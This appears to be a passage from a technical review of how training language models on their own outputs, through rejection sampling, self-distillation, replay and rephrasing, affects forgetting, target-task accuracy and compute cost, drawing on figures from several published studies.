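The order reverses, and reinforcement learning forgets less, if the model starts with two peaks, at −3.5 and 0.5. Reinforcement learning moves the second peak from 0.5 toward 3.5 and leaves the first almost unchanged. Fine-tuning also moves the second peak, but it takes probability from the first as well, because none of its training samples come from there. Fine-tuning lost 0.12 of the old overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this loss but also prevented the model from learning the new task. When the researchers moved the new task further from the model's second peak, reinforcement learning began to forget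 too.

A language model surely has more than one peak, so the second case is more realistic. But the fine-tuning samples in the simulation come from outside the model, as the 70B model's answers do. The simulation doesn't cover training on data sampled once from the model itself, so it doesn't explain why those data caused so much forgetting.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how much the trained model's answers on the new task differ from the original model's. They measure this as KL(original‖trained), averaged over questions from the new task, which requires no data from older tasks.

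They tested the idea on the digit-parity task described earlier. The small network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as its loss of accuracy on those pictures. They trained the network about 500 times with each of several methods. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted all the methods with an R² of 0.96, so it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL divergence predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight change is a poor predictor of forgetting.

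The R² was 0.71 for language models. These experiments trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool calls, using many settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their older skills, while the fine-tuned models lost more and more of theirs. The fine-tuning answers for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, not from the model itself.

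A change in answer format can't easily explain all of this loss. Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the models and compared the internal representations before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the relationships among the paragraphs stayed the same, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and a fine-tuned model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

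To find out whether freshness or learning from wrong answers explains the difference, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Uses correct answers only | Also uses wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from the current model | REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which raises the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones |

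Models trained with either method in the top row forgot little, and those trained with either method in the bottom row forgot much more, so wrong answers didn't cause the difference. But the fixed answers all came from other models, and the table doesn't include answers that the model itself wrote before training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of which model wrote the answers from the effect of when they were sampled.

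The parity task offers indirect evidence on this point. Shenfeld and colleagues built an ideal training set with labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the original network's. Sampling once and filtering aims for the same distribution, as the theory section explained. Fine-tuning on the ideal set caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. In this toy task, the balance depended on the content of the data rather than on how recently they were sampled.

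This makes the failure of self-output data in *Retaining by Doing* more surprising. The results may differ because the parity task has only ten labels, whereas five written solutions are a tiny sample of the ways a language model might answer a question. A model that memorizes those five can move far from the distribution they came from. On IFEval, training on self-output data moved Llama 3.2 1B by a KL divergence of 52.4, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

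Chen and colleagues also question how reliably KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their 18 runs with the two smaller models, the correlation was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). On MMLU, Qwen diverged less when trained on its own answers (3.0) than on the 70B model's (9.2), but it forgot more. The correlation is weak partly because it pools different tasks. Llama's divergence on Countdown under GRPO was 70.6 and it forgot nothing, while a divergence of 3.0 on MMLU came with a 14-point loss. Within each combination of model and task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

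### Why do results on data sampled once conflict?

Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both sampled answers once from the starting model, removed the wrong ones and fine-tuned on the rest. Their experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Wu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target tasks | Programming, mathematics | Instructions, knowledge questions, number puzzles |
| Candidates per question | 32 | 5 |
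| Answers kept | The most predictable correct one | All correct ones |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ for small models, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for large ones |
| Weights trained | A LoRA correction | Apparently all |
| Measure of forgetting | Relative change | Change in points |

The difference in measure explains little of the gap between the two papers' results. Converted to points, the average non-target loss in Wu and colleagues' self-output runs is at most 1.4, or 5.3 if the suspicious ARC score for Gemma is correct. *Retaining by Doing* reports losses of 3.0 to 34.6 points for its small models.

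The learning rate is a stronger candidate. The small models trained at five times Wu and colleagues' rate, and a rate that suits LoRA is often too high for training all the weights. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵, self-output data caused less forgetting, but the models failed to reach the same target accuracy even after ten epochs. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models trained at a quarter of Wu and colleagues' rate and still forgot more with self-output data than with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues varied the rate only for reference answers and masked reference answers, so nobody knows how their self-output data would perform at a higher rate.

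LoRA may reduce forgetting by limiting what training can change, but the evidence is mixed. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

Choosing the most predictable answer for training could help or hurt. As the theory section showed, the loss then starts low, but the target distribution is further from the original model, which could matter in a long training run.

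The tasks differ in how easily wrong reasoning can pass the filter. On a question with four choices, a model that only guesses has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries, so the MMLU data for a weak model probably contain a lot of bad reasoning. But when Wu and colleagues deliberately trained models on wrong programs, the models still forgot little, so bad reasoning alone is unlikely to cause the forgetting.

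The most important difference may be how much the models learned. Wu and colleagues' models gained only two or three points on their target tasks, whereas some of the gains in *Retaining by Doing* exceeded 20. A model that hardly changes has little opportunity to forget, so both results could be right if training on stored answers is harmless for small improvements and damaging for large ones. Reinforcement learning would still have an advantage, because it improved Llama's Countdown score by 60 points with no loss elsewhere.

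To settle the question, researchers could train one model on MBPP and on Countdown while varying three choices: whether to sample answers once or every epoch, whether to keep all correct answers or only the most predictable one, and whether to train a LoRA correction or all the weights. They would run each of the eight combinations with several learning rates and random seeds, for the same number of training steps. They would then compare forgetting at equal gains on the target task, scored both with and without a strict answer format. A first test that needs less compute would repeat the MMLU experiment with the 1B model and change only the learning rate and the use of LoRA.

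### Self-generated text in place of old training data

Developers can also use a model's own text to preserve its old skills while it learns the new task from ordinary data. An established remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new. Those data are often secret or too large to keep, but a language model can generate similar text. Marek and colleagues generated it from a frozen copy of the original model and minimized

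total loss = loss on the new task + λ · KL(original‖current), measured on the generated text

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the start the two models are identical, so the penalty is zero. It grows only if the model's predictions on the old kind of text begin to change. No correctness filter is necessary, since the aim is to keep the model as it was.

In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model lost the ability to do the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one, but it retained them all when training included self-generated examples of those tasks. In the experiment with the 205-million-parameter model, self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data.

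A chat model is trained to answer users, so it isn't obvious how to make it write general text. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the special token that marks the beginning of a document. The model wrote passages like those in its pretraining data, including medical abstracts, stories and Python programs. With these passages as replay, training it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, caused almost no forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

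The KL penalty worked equally well when the researchers used pretraining data from OLMo 3, a different model. But training directly on the next tokens of that text increased forgetting, probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar distribution. The KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's existing predictions.

Replay also allows training at a high learning rate with little forgetting. Without it, a lower rate reduces forgetting but requires proportionally more steps. The method fails when a model has no spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. The evidence for large models is limited because, except for Llama, the models had fewer than 210 million parameters, and most had under 50 million.

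Replay restrains the model on text unrelated to the new task, which is what Scholz and colleagues thought token masking lacked.

### Scoring the model's attempts with a demonstration in view

Fresh sampling usually requires a way to check answers. The MIT version of SDFT mentioned earlier, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), avoids this requirement by using a demonstration, such as a worked solution. The model first answers the question as the student, without the demonstration. The same model then acts as the teacher: given the demonstration, it computes the probability of each token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

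In its simplest form, the score for a token is

score = log p(token | question, demonstration, preceding tokens) − log p(token | question, preceding tokens)

Suppose the student answers "What is 3 + 4?" with "The sum is 8", having given "8" a probability of 0.3. The teacher, which is shown the correct solution, gives "8" a probability of 0.02, so the score for "8" is log(0.02/0.3), or −2.7. The words "The sum is" score near zero if seeing the solution barely changes their probabilities. Training therefore corrects the wrong number without changing the wording, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same solution would also teach the student the solution's wording.

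Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on three tasks and measured its average score on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training. They chose each method's settings by target accuracy.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Older benchmarks | Self-distillation | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
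| Tool calls | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation did better on every new task and kept nearly all of the model's performance on older tasks. After ordinary training on chemistry, more than half of the total drop on older tasks came from IFEval, where the score fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, so this drop too may partly reflect a change of style.

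Shenfeld and colleagues also compared fresh sampling with rephrased data on the tool calls. They had the teacher write answers with the demonstrations in view, then fine-tuned the student on those stored answers, which is essentially Yang and colleagues' method. This beat ordinary fine-tuning but did worse than having the teacher score the student's own new attempts, although the same teacher supplied the information in both cases.

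Self-distillation depends on how well the model can use a demonstration. On the chemistry task, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but four points higher with the 7B model and seven points higher with the 14B. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Student models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they were given no text, because the teacher model was given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these phrases.

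Zhao and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2026. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), their teacher receives privileged information, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, and scores attempts that the student wrote without that information.

### Accuracy compared with reinforcement learning

Less forgetting would not be worth lower accuracy on the target task. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task. Each problem starts with a range of integers, filters and transforms them in several steps, and asks for a result such as the sum or median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with LoRA.

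For the easy and mixed sets of 100 questions, both methods drew 19,200 answers. Rejection sampling drew all of them from the original model and kept every distinct correct one, while GRPO drew 64 per step from the current model for 300 steps. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for each rejection-sampling dataset but used a single recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning shouldn't explain a GRPO advantage. The original model scored 67.3%, and the trained models averaged these scores over three runs:

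| Training questions | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed questions that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Rejection sampling barely changed the model's accuracy under greedy decoding, but it raised accuracy on random samples from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Better formatting alone could explain that gain, because GRPO with a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy on random samples to 60.3%.

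GRPO's advantage came mostly from hard problems. The original model solved 29% of them, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter, so limiting the number of answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, might narrow the gap. GRPO doesn't seem to have added new abilities. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 98% of a 100-problem sample and the GRPO models about 96%.

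Fresh sampling explains some of the gap. When Chaudhry split rejection sampling into three rounds, accuracy on the 73 questions rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The rest could come from even fresher samples, since GRPO resampled 300 times, or from GRPO's use of wrong answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. GRPO's models also wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, but they stayed at least six points ahead even when those cases were counted in the way least favorable to them.

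Other studies found smaller differences. Chaudhry cites *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), in which Xiong and colleagues found that filtered fine-tuning on samples from the current model performs close to GRPO. It also performed close to GRPO in the chemistry experiment in *RL's Razor*, but fell far behind on the Countdown task in *Retaining by Doing*.

How often a developer needs to resample also seems to depend on the goal. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes training a model to reason more briefly. Continual resampling shortened the answers quickly and preserved accuracy. Resampling only about every 50 steps, for seven rounds and 350 steps in total, shortened them modestly and lowered accuracy substantially. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, resampling once per epoch was enough to limit forgetting.

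In theory, stale samples can even reduce the number of training steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyze a model that chooses among K answers with different average rewards and gives the best answer a small initial probability x. If the model resamples at every step, a suboptimal answer can dominate early, and escaping it takes on the order of 1/x^(K−1) steps. If it keeps each set of samples for about 1/x steps, the fixed target preserves the best answer's share, and training takes only on the order of (1/x) · log(1/x) steps. With three answers and x = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 steps with constant resampling and 460 with stale samples, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires every answer to receive some reward, so it doesn't cover a filter that gives wrong answers zero.

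## Measurements of compute cost

Sampling answers takes computing time, whether developers do it once before training or again at every step. Wu and colleagues measured how long each of their methods took to prepare its training data, in GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). For Llama 3 8B Instruct on MBPP, they report these times:

| Training answers | Examples | Preparation time | Time per example |
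|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 374 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked reference | 374 | 4.5 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| Rephrased | 327 | 36.8 minutes | 6.8 seconds |
| Self-output | 213 | 16.8 hours | 284 seconds |

The paper doesn't give the last column, which is the preparation time divided by the number of training examples. A self-output example took about 40 times as long to prepare as a rephrased one and about 400 times as long as a masked one. The paper's text gives more than 18 hours for self-output data and 4 minutes for masking, which differ slightly from the times in its table.

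On MBPP, self-output data took 12 hours for the smaller Gemma 2 IT 2B, while rephrasing took 30 minutes and masking took 5. On MATH, self-output data took two days or more for both models. Rephrasing took 29 minutes for Llama and 39 for Gemma, and masking took 7 minutes for Llama and 8 for Gemma.

Training took at most two GPU hours on MBPP and four to six on MATH, so most of the computing went into generating answers that the model never trained on. The Llama model trained on self-output data solved two more of the 378 MBPP test problems than the one trained on masked references.

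### Why did sampling take so long?

The paper doesn't break down the 16.8 hours, but a rough calculation suggests that better software could have saved most of that time. The model wrote 32 candidates for each of 464 problems (374 for training and 90 for validation), which makes 14,848 candidates at about 4.1 seconds each. Rephrasing the same problems once would have taken 4.8 seconds per answer. Since these times are close, the time needed to generate self-output data seems to grow roughly in proportion to N.

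Four seconds is a long time for one short program. One of the self-output training sets in the paper contains 65,602 tokens, which is about 300 per answer if it has the usual 213 answers. At that length, the 14,848 candidates come to about 4.5 million tokens. A standard estimate of the arithmetic is

operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. The A100 GPU that Wu and colleagues used can perform up to about 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the arithmetic would take less than four minutes at full speed. The job took more than 250 times as long.

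No GPU generates text at its full computing speed, because it must read the model's weights from memory for every new token. Llama's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and this version of the A100 reads about 1,555 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 97 tokens per second when it writes one answer at a time. Batching avoids this limit by generating many answers side by side, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. The job ran at an estimated 74 tokens per second, which suggests that Wu and colleagues generated their candidates one at a time or in very small batches.

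Other figures in the paper fit this explanation. Gemma has a third of Llama's parameters but took 71% as long to generate its candidates, and it took slightly longer than Llama to compute the masks. Answering each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once took 4.5 GPU hours, or 12 seconds per question. Some of the 16.8 hours may also have gone to running unit tests while the GPU was idle. At one second per program, testing all the candidates one after another would take 4.1 hours.

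*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B rephrased 72 billion tokens of web text in 2,095 H100 GPU-hours, or about 9,500 tokens of source text per second on each GPU. At that speed, Llama would generate the MBPP candidates in about eight minutes. This estimate is optimistic, since the H100 is two to three times as fast as the A100 and the rephrased text may have been shorter than the source. But even at a tenth of the speed, the job would take about 80 minutes instead of 16.8 hours. Sampling 32 candidates would still take many times more GPU time than rephrasing once, because batching speeds up both.

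Rephrasing MATH took Llama less time than rephrasing MBPP, although the standard MATH training set has 7,500 problems, about 20 times as many as MBPP's. Wu and colleagues may have used only part of MATH or batched that job better, so their "two days or more" can't be converted into compute per candidate.

### A general formula

Hours depend on the software and the GPU, so counting operations gives a fairer comparison between methods. Suppose there are Q questions with u tokens each, and a model with M parameters writes N candidates of L tokens for each question. Checking one candidate costs v. A share s of all candidates passes the filter, and a share y of the questions ends up with a training answer. This share y is the yield. If the developer keeps one answer per question and trains for e epochs, the costs are

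sampling = 2M · Q · (u + N·L)

checking = Q · N · v

scoring = 2M · Q · N · s · L

training = 6M · Q · y · e · (u + L)

The formula for sampling assumes that the software reads each question once and reuses the result for all N candidates. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading or writing, because computing the weight changes takes about twice as many as predicting the tokens. (LoRA needs somewhat fewer, since most of the weights are frozen.) Dividing the total by the number of training examples, Q·y, gives

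cost per kept example = [ 2M(u + N·L) + N·v + 2M·N·s·L ] / y + 6M·e·(u + L)

The terms in square brackets are the compute used for preparation, which per kept example is proportional to 1/y, where y is the yield. If the yield falls from 100% to 50%, each kept example takes twice as much compute to prepare but no more to train on. For Llama on MBPP the yield was 57%, so failed questions raised the preparation compute per kept example by about three quarters.

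By the formula, if questions are short, sampling 32 candidates takes 64 operations per parameter for each token of answer length, while one epoch of training on a single answer takes six. Sampling therefore takes as much arithmetic as about 11 epochs on one answer per question. With a yield of 57%, it takes as much as about 19 epochs on the surviving answers. Scoring takes as many operations per token as sampling but runs much faster. Software can skip the scoring pass by recording the probabilities during sampling.

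*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) uses the same operation counts for rephrasing. If a rewriting model with Mᵣ parameters rewrites a share R of a dataset of D tokens, and a model with M parameters then trains on the result once, the total is

total = 6M·D + 2Mᵣ·D·R + 2Mᵣ·D·R

The second term covers reading the source text and the third covers writing the new version, assuming both are the same length. If a model rewrites all of its own training data, the rewriting takes four operations per parameter per token, or two thirds of the compute for one epoch of training.

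Training in repeated rounds uses compute to sample new answers in each round, and reinforcement learning does so at every step. But sampling answers step by step takes about as much compute as sampling the same number in advance, if the answers are equally long and the software batches them equally well. Chaudhry's comparison of GRPO and rejection sampling gave both methods the same number of answers, so it was also close to a comparison at equal sampling compute.

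### The cost of the reference answers

The zero for reference answers in Wu and colleagues' table covers only computing time after the dataset exists, so it leaves out the work of writing the 374 programs. If a programmer earning $30 an hour took ten minutes for each, the programs would cost $1,870. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 16.8 GPU hours would cost about $34, or 16 cents for each self-output example that passed the filter.

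*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and model-generated data at equal budgets, and prices 10,000 human samples at $13,000, or $1.30 each. These samples seem to be judgments about which of two answers is better, so a full worked solution would presumably cost more. The paper tests both kinds of data at budgets from $100 to $1,000, but $1,000 buys fewer than 800 human samples, too few to train on meaningfully. It therefore adds the $13,000 budget for human data alone, to test whether human data catches up with a much larger budget.

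Self-output data also takes human work, because people usually write the unit tests or answer key it needs. It saves the most human work when a check is much easier to write than a solution, or when one check can be used on many candidates. Masking and rephrasing save no human work, because both start from a complete reference answer.

Reusing training examples can be worthwhile when they are expensive. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates how the cheapest way to train a model from scratch changes as the price of data rises relative to the price of computing. When the price rises a thousandfold, from that of web text to that of expert labels, the best share of the budget for data rises from 12% to 86%. The best plan then uses about a hundredth as much data and a model about a twentieth of the size, and it repeats the data about 1,250 times instead of three. The calculation is based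 on experiments with small models, each trained on a single GPU, so the exact figures may not apply to fine-tuning. Training a model on its own outputs is another way to reuse an expensive question, since the model can generate new answers to it.

### Stopping early on easy questions

Sampling 32 candidate answers for every question uses most of the compute on the questions that need the fewest samples. If the model solves a question half the time, it takes two tries on average to get a correct answer, and the other 30 candidates only add more answers to choose from.

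A developer can instead sample until one candidate passes the filter and give up after N failures. With a success rate of p, this takes (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p candidates per question on average. The chance of finding an answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N, as before, so the average number of candidates per kept example is 1/p for any N.

| Success rate p | Candidates per kept example, always sampling 32 | Stopping at the first correct answer |
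|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 116 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1,016 | 1,000 |

Early stopping saves 94% of the sampling on problems that the model solves half the time, but less than 2% on those that it solves once in a thousand tries. The total saving therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard problems. For the 100 problems in the earlier example based on Deng and colleagues' figures (40 easy, 42 intermediate and 18 hard), a fixed budget requires 3,200 candidates and early stopping requires about 700, a saving of 78%. The 18 hard problems account for about 576 of those 700.

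Checking each answer before sampling the next would interfere with batching, but a developer can sample four at a time and check each group before starting the next. In the same example, that would take about 915 candidates, still a saving of 71%. These savings are calculated, and real savings would be smaller if the hard questions also have the longest answers.

Stopping early on easy questions lets the developer sample more candidates for hard ones. Suppose 50 questions have a success rate of 0.5 and 50 have a success rate of 0.01. With 32 candidates per question, about 14 of the hard questions get a correct answer. If the model stops early on the easy questions, the same 3,200 candidates allow about 62 for each hard question, and about 23 hard questions get a correct answer. This only helps if the filter is precise, since extra samples did little good with a loose filter in Zhou and colleagues'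 programming experiment.

Early stopping also changes which answer enters the training set. The developer keeps the first correct candidate, which is a random one, instead of choosing the most predictable of many. A compromise is to stop after, say, four correct answers and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. This takes about 4/p candidates per question if the limit is high enough. Wu and colleagues left the trade-off between compute and performance for later work.

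If questions are plentiful, it may be better to add questions than candidates. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyze a related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model trains on scores that imitate human preferences. They ask how many answers K to sample per question when the aim is to estimate the average score accurately on a fixed budget. If reading a question costs c_read and writing one answer costs c_write, their bound on the error is smallest at

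K = (c_read / c_write)^(2/3), or 1 if this is below 1

If reading the question takes eight times as much compute as writing an answer, as it may with a long document and a short reply, the best number of answers per question, K, is four. For a short programming problem, writing an answer takes more compute than reading the question, so the best K is one. A second version of the rule, based on variances, allows a larger K if scores vary more between answers to the same question than between questions.

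The rule doesn't directly apply to self-output data, where a question without a correct answer contributes nothing. It also depends on new questions requiring only the time to read them. MBPP has a fixed number of problems, and each new one would need its own unit tests.

Developers can also vary the amount of compute they use between rounds. *Spend Wisely* (2025) compares schedules that increase the number of samples from one round to the next, and measures their compute in operations. In its image-denoising experiments, generating one sample takes many passes through the network, so generation uses much more compute than usual. Each configuration took about 100 GPU hours.

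### Many answers from a small model or few from a large one

The operation count is proportional to the number of parameters, so a small model can write several answers for the price of one from a large model. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, used this to compare training data at equal sampling cost. If a small and a large model write answers of the same length, the costs are equal when

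samples from the small model = samples from the large model × (large model's parameters / small model's parameters)

They sampled from the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters. At the low budget, the 27B model wrote one answer per question and the 9B model wrote three. At the high budget, they wrote 10 and 30. The researchers removed the answers with a wrong final result and trained three models on each set for the same number of steps. The table lists how much higher the accuracy was, in relative terms, after training on the 9B model's answers instead of the 27B model's:

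| Model trained | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These gains are modest but all in the same direction. For a model that scores 40%, a relative gain of 4% is 1.6 points. Surprisingly, the last row shows that the 27B model learned more from the smaller model's answers than from its own, so a model's own answers aren't always its best training data for the same amount of compute.

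The small model's advantage came from the quantity of its samples. At the low and high budgets, they solved 11% and 6% more of the MATH questions and contained 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per question. When Bansal and colleagues instead sampled one answer per question from each model, the 27B model's answers gave better training data. They suggest that this explains why earlier researchers preferred large models. In Singh and colleagues' comparison of the two PaLM 2 models, for example, the larger model's samples had taken more compute to produce.

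The small model also reached correct answers through bad reasoning more often. Bansal and colleagues checked 50 solutions from each model by hand and found that the rate was 7% higher for the 9B model on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. These differences amount to only a few solutions, but an automatic check of 500 solutions found a similar pattern. When Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the trained models' solutions, it rated the reasoning of those trained on the 9B model's answers no worse than that of the others.

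A further test separated the benefit of solving more questions from that of having several answers to each. The researchers sampled 30 answers per question from the 9B model and trained on either all the correct ones or just one per question. Keeping one correct answer per question worked better than sampling only once, and keeping all of them worked better still. Discarding the other correct answers loses variety without reducing the compute used for sampling. The extra answers might not help with forgetting, which this experiment didn't measure.

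Google doesn't publish the sizes of its commercial models, so the researchers matched them by price instead of by operations. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30, so they compared one answer from Pro with 35 from Flash. The Flash answers solved 81% of the MATH training questions and the Pro answers 61.1%. Compared with training on the Pro answers, training on the Flash answers gave relative gains of 31.6% for Gemma 7B, 14.4% for Gemma 2 9B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 27B. Using only five Flash answers, which cost about a seventh as much as one Pro answer, still gave gains of 5.7% to 19.1%. Prices reflect business decisions as well as computing, so this comparison is a better measure of what a developer would spend than of computing efficiency.

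The advantage of small models depends on the filter and the task. Without an answer key to filter them, more than 65% of the Gemma 2 answers were wrong, and the 27B model's answers were slightly better training data than the smaller model's. They were still better after a judging model cut the share of wrong answers to about 25%. Flash kept its advantage over Pro in the same test. Without any filter, however, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B learned more from five Flash answers per question than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers. For programming, the researchers sampled answers to MBPP problems and tested the trained models on HumanEval. At the high budget, both Gemma 2 models solved about the same share of the MBPP problems, and Gemma 7B learned more from the larger model's answers.

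Operation counts are also only a rough guide to the compute cost of a large model. Yu and Xiong found that a 4-billion-parameter model took only 2.2 times as long as a 1-billion-parameter model to rephrase the same text, despite having four times as many parameters. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the right ratio may depend on the hardware, which their formula ignores.

### Rephrasing at the scale of pretraining

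The largest published figures for compute cost come from pretraining, where developers have started to rephrase web text to get more good data from it. A different model usually does the rephrasing, so the trained model isn't learning from its own outputs, but the same cost formula applies.

Yu and Xiong compared three rewriting methods on 72 billion tokens of web text. WRAP prompts Mistral 7B to rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, and ReWire prompts Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to reason about each page before rewriting it. Their method, RePro, uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite pages. The reward favors higher-quality text that keeps the meaning, structure and approximate length of the original.

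*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens. The researchers used SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, to turn web pages into tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and lists of questions and answers.

| Method | Rephrasing model | Tokens | H100 hours | Hours per billion tokens |
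|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePro | OLMo 2 1B | 72 billion | 727 | 10 |
| RePro | Qwen3-4B | 72 billion | 1,728 | 24 |
| WRAP | Mistral 7B | 72 billion | 2,095 | 29 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | About 14,700 | 30 |
| ReWire | Llama 3.3 70B | 72 billion | 63,360 | 880 |

The RePro figures include 29 hours of reinforcement learning for the 1B model and 192 for the 4B model. The token counts aren't quite comparable, because FinePhrase's are for generated text and the others are for source text. Niklaus and colleagues list about 352,000 hours for ReWire's full dataset of 400 billion tokens. That is exactly the rate in the table, so the two ReWire figures probably share a source and don't confirm each other.

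ReWire took 30 times as long as WRAP with a model only ten times as large. ReWire also has the model write out its reasoning, which takes time but isn't included in the dataset. All of these jobs were far more efficient than the sampling on MBPP, which ran at an estimated 74 tokens per second. At that rate, 72 billion tokens would take about 270,000 GPU hours.

After rephrasing, Yu and Xiong scored every text with a quality classifier and kept the best 7.2 billion of the 72 billion tokens. They then trained on these mixed with 7.2 billion tokens of the best original text. The 727 hours come to about 100 hours per billion rephrased tokens kept.

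Rephrasing uses compute that could instead go to longer training. Yu and Xiong compared the two uses by training two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained one on the mixture containing rephrased text for 28.8 billion tokens, counting repetitions. For the other, they used the compute for rephrasing to train longer, on 115.2 billion tokens drawn from the best 28.8 billion tokens of original text. The average score over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, was 0.297 with rephrased text and 0.279 without.

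A weakness of this comparison is that a developer could have used the same compute better than the equal-compute run did. In the main experiments, the same model scored 0.286 after training on only the best 7.2 billion tokens of original text, repeated to reach 28.8 billion. The equal-compute run used four times as much training and still did worse, evidently because it had to include lower-quality text.

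A result for a 2.8-billion-parameter model is more convincing. Training it on the best original text for 84.7 billion tokens instead of 55.9 billion raised its score only from 0.354 to 0.356. With rephrased text, it reached 0.367 after 55.9 billion tokens. By the operation count, the extra training took about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Rephrasing took more, at least 5.8 × 10²⁰, but the extra training had raised the score so little that a slightly longer run would hardly have closed the gap.

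Using a larger model to rephrase text seems to bring little benefit. Niklaus and colleagues had five sizes of Gemma 3 turn web pages into mathematics problems, then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data from each. Its average score on 12 benchmarks was 13.8 with data from the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, 15.3 with the 1B version and 14.8 with the 27B version. A 6.2-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern, scoring 16.9 with data from the 1B version, 17.1 with the 12B and 16.7 with the 27B. Bansal and colleagues had found that a small model is the better choice if it can write more answers with the same compute. Here the 1B version did about as well as the larger ones with the same amount of text, so using it saved compute.

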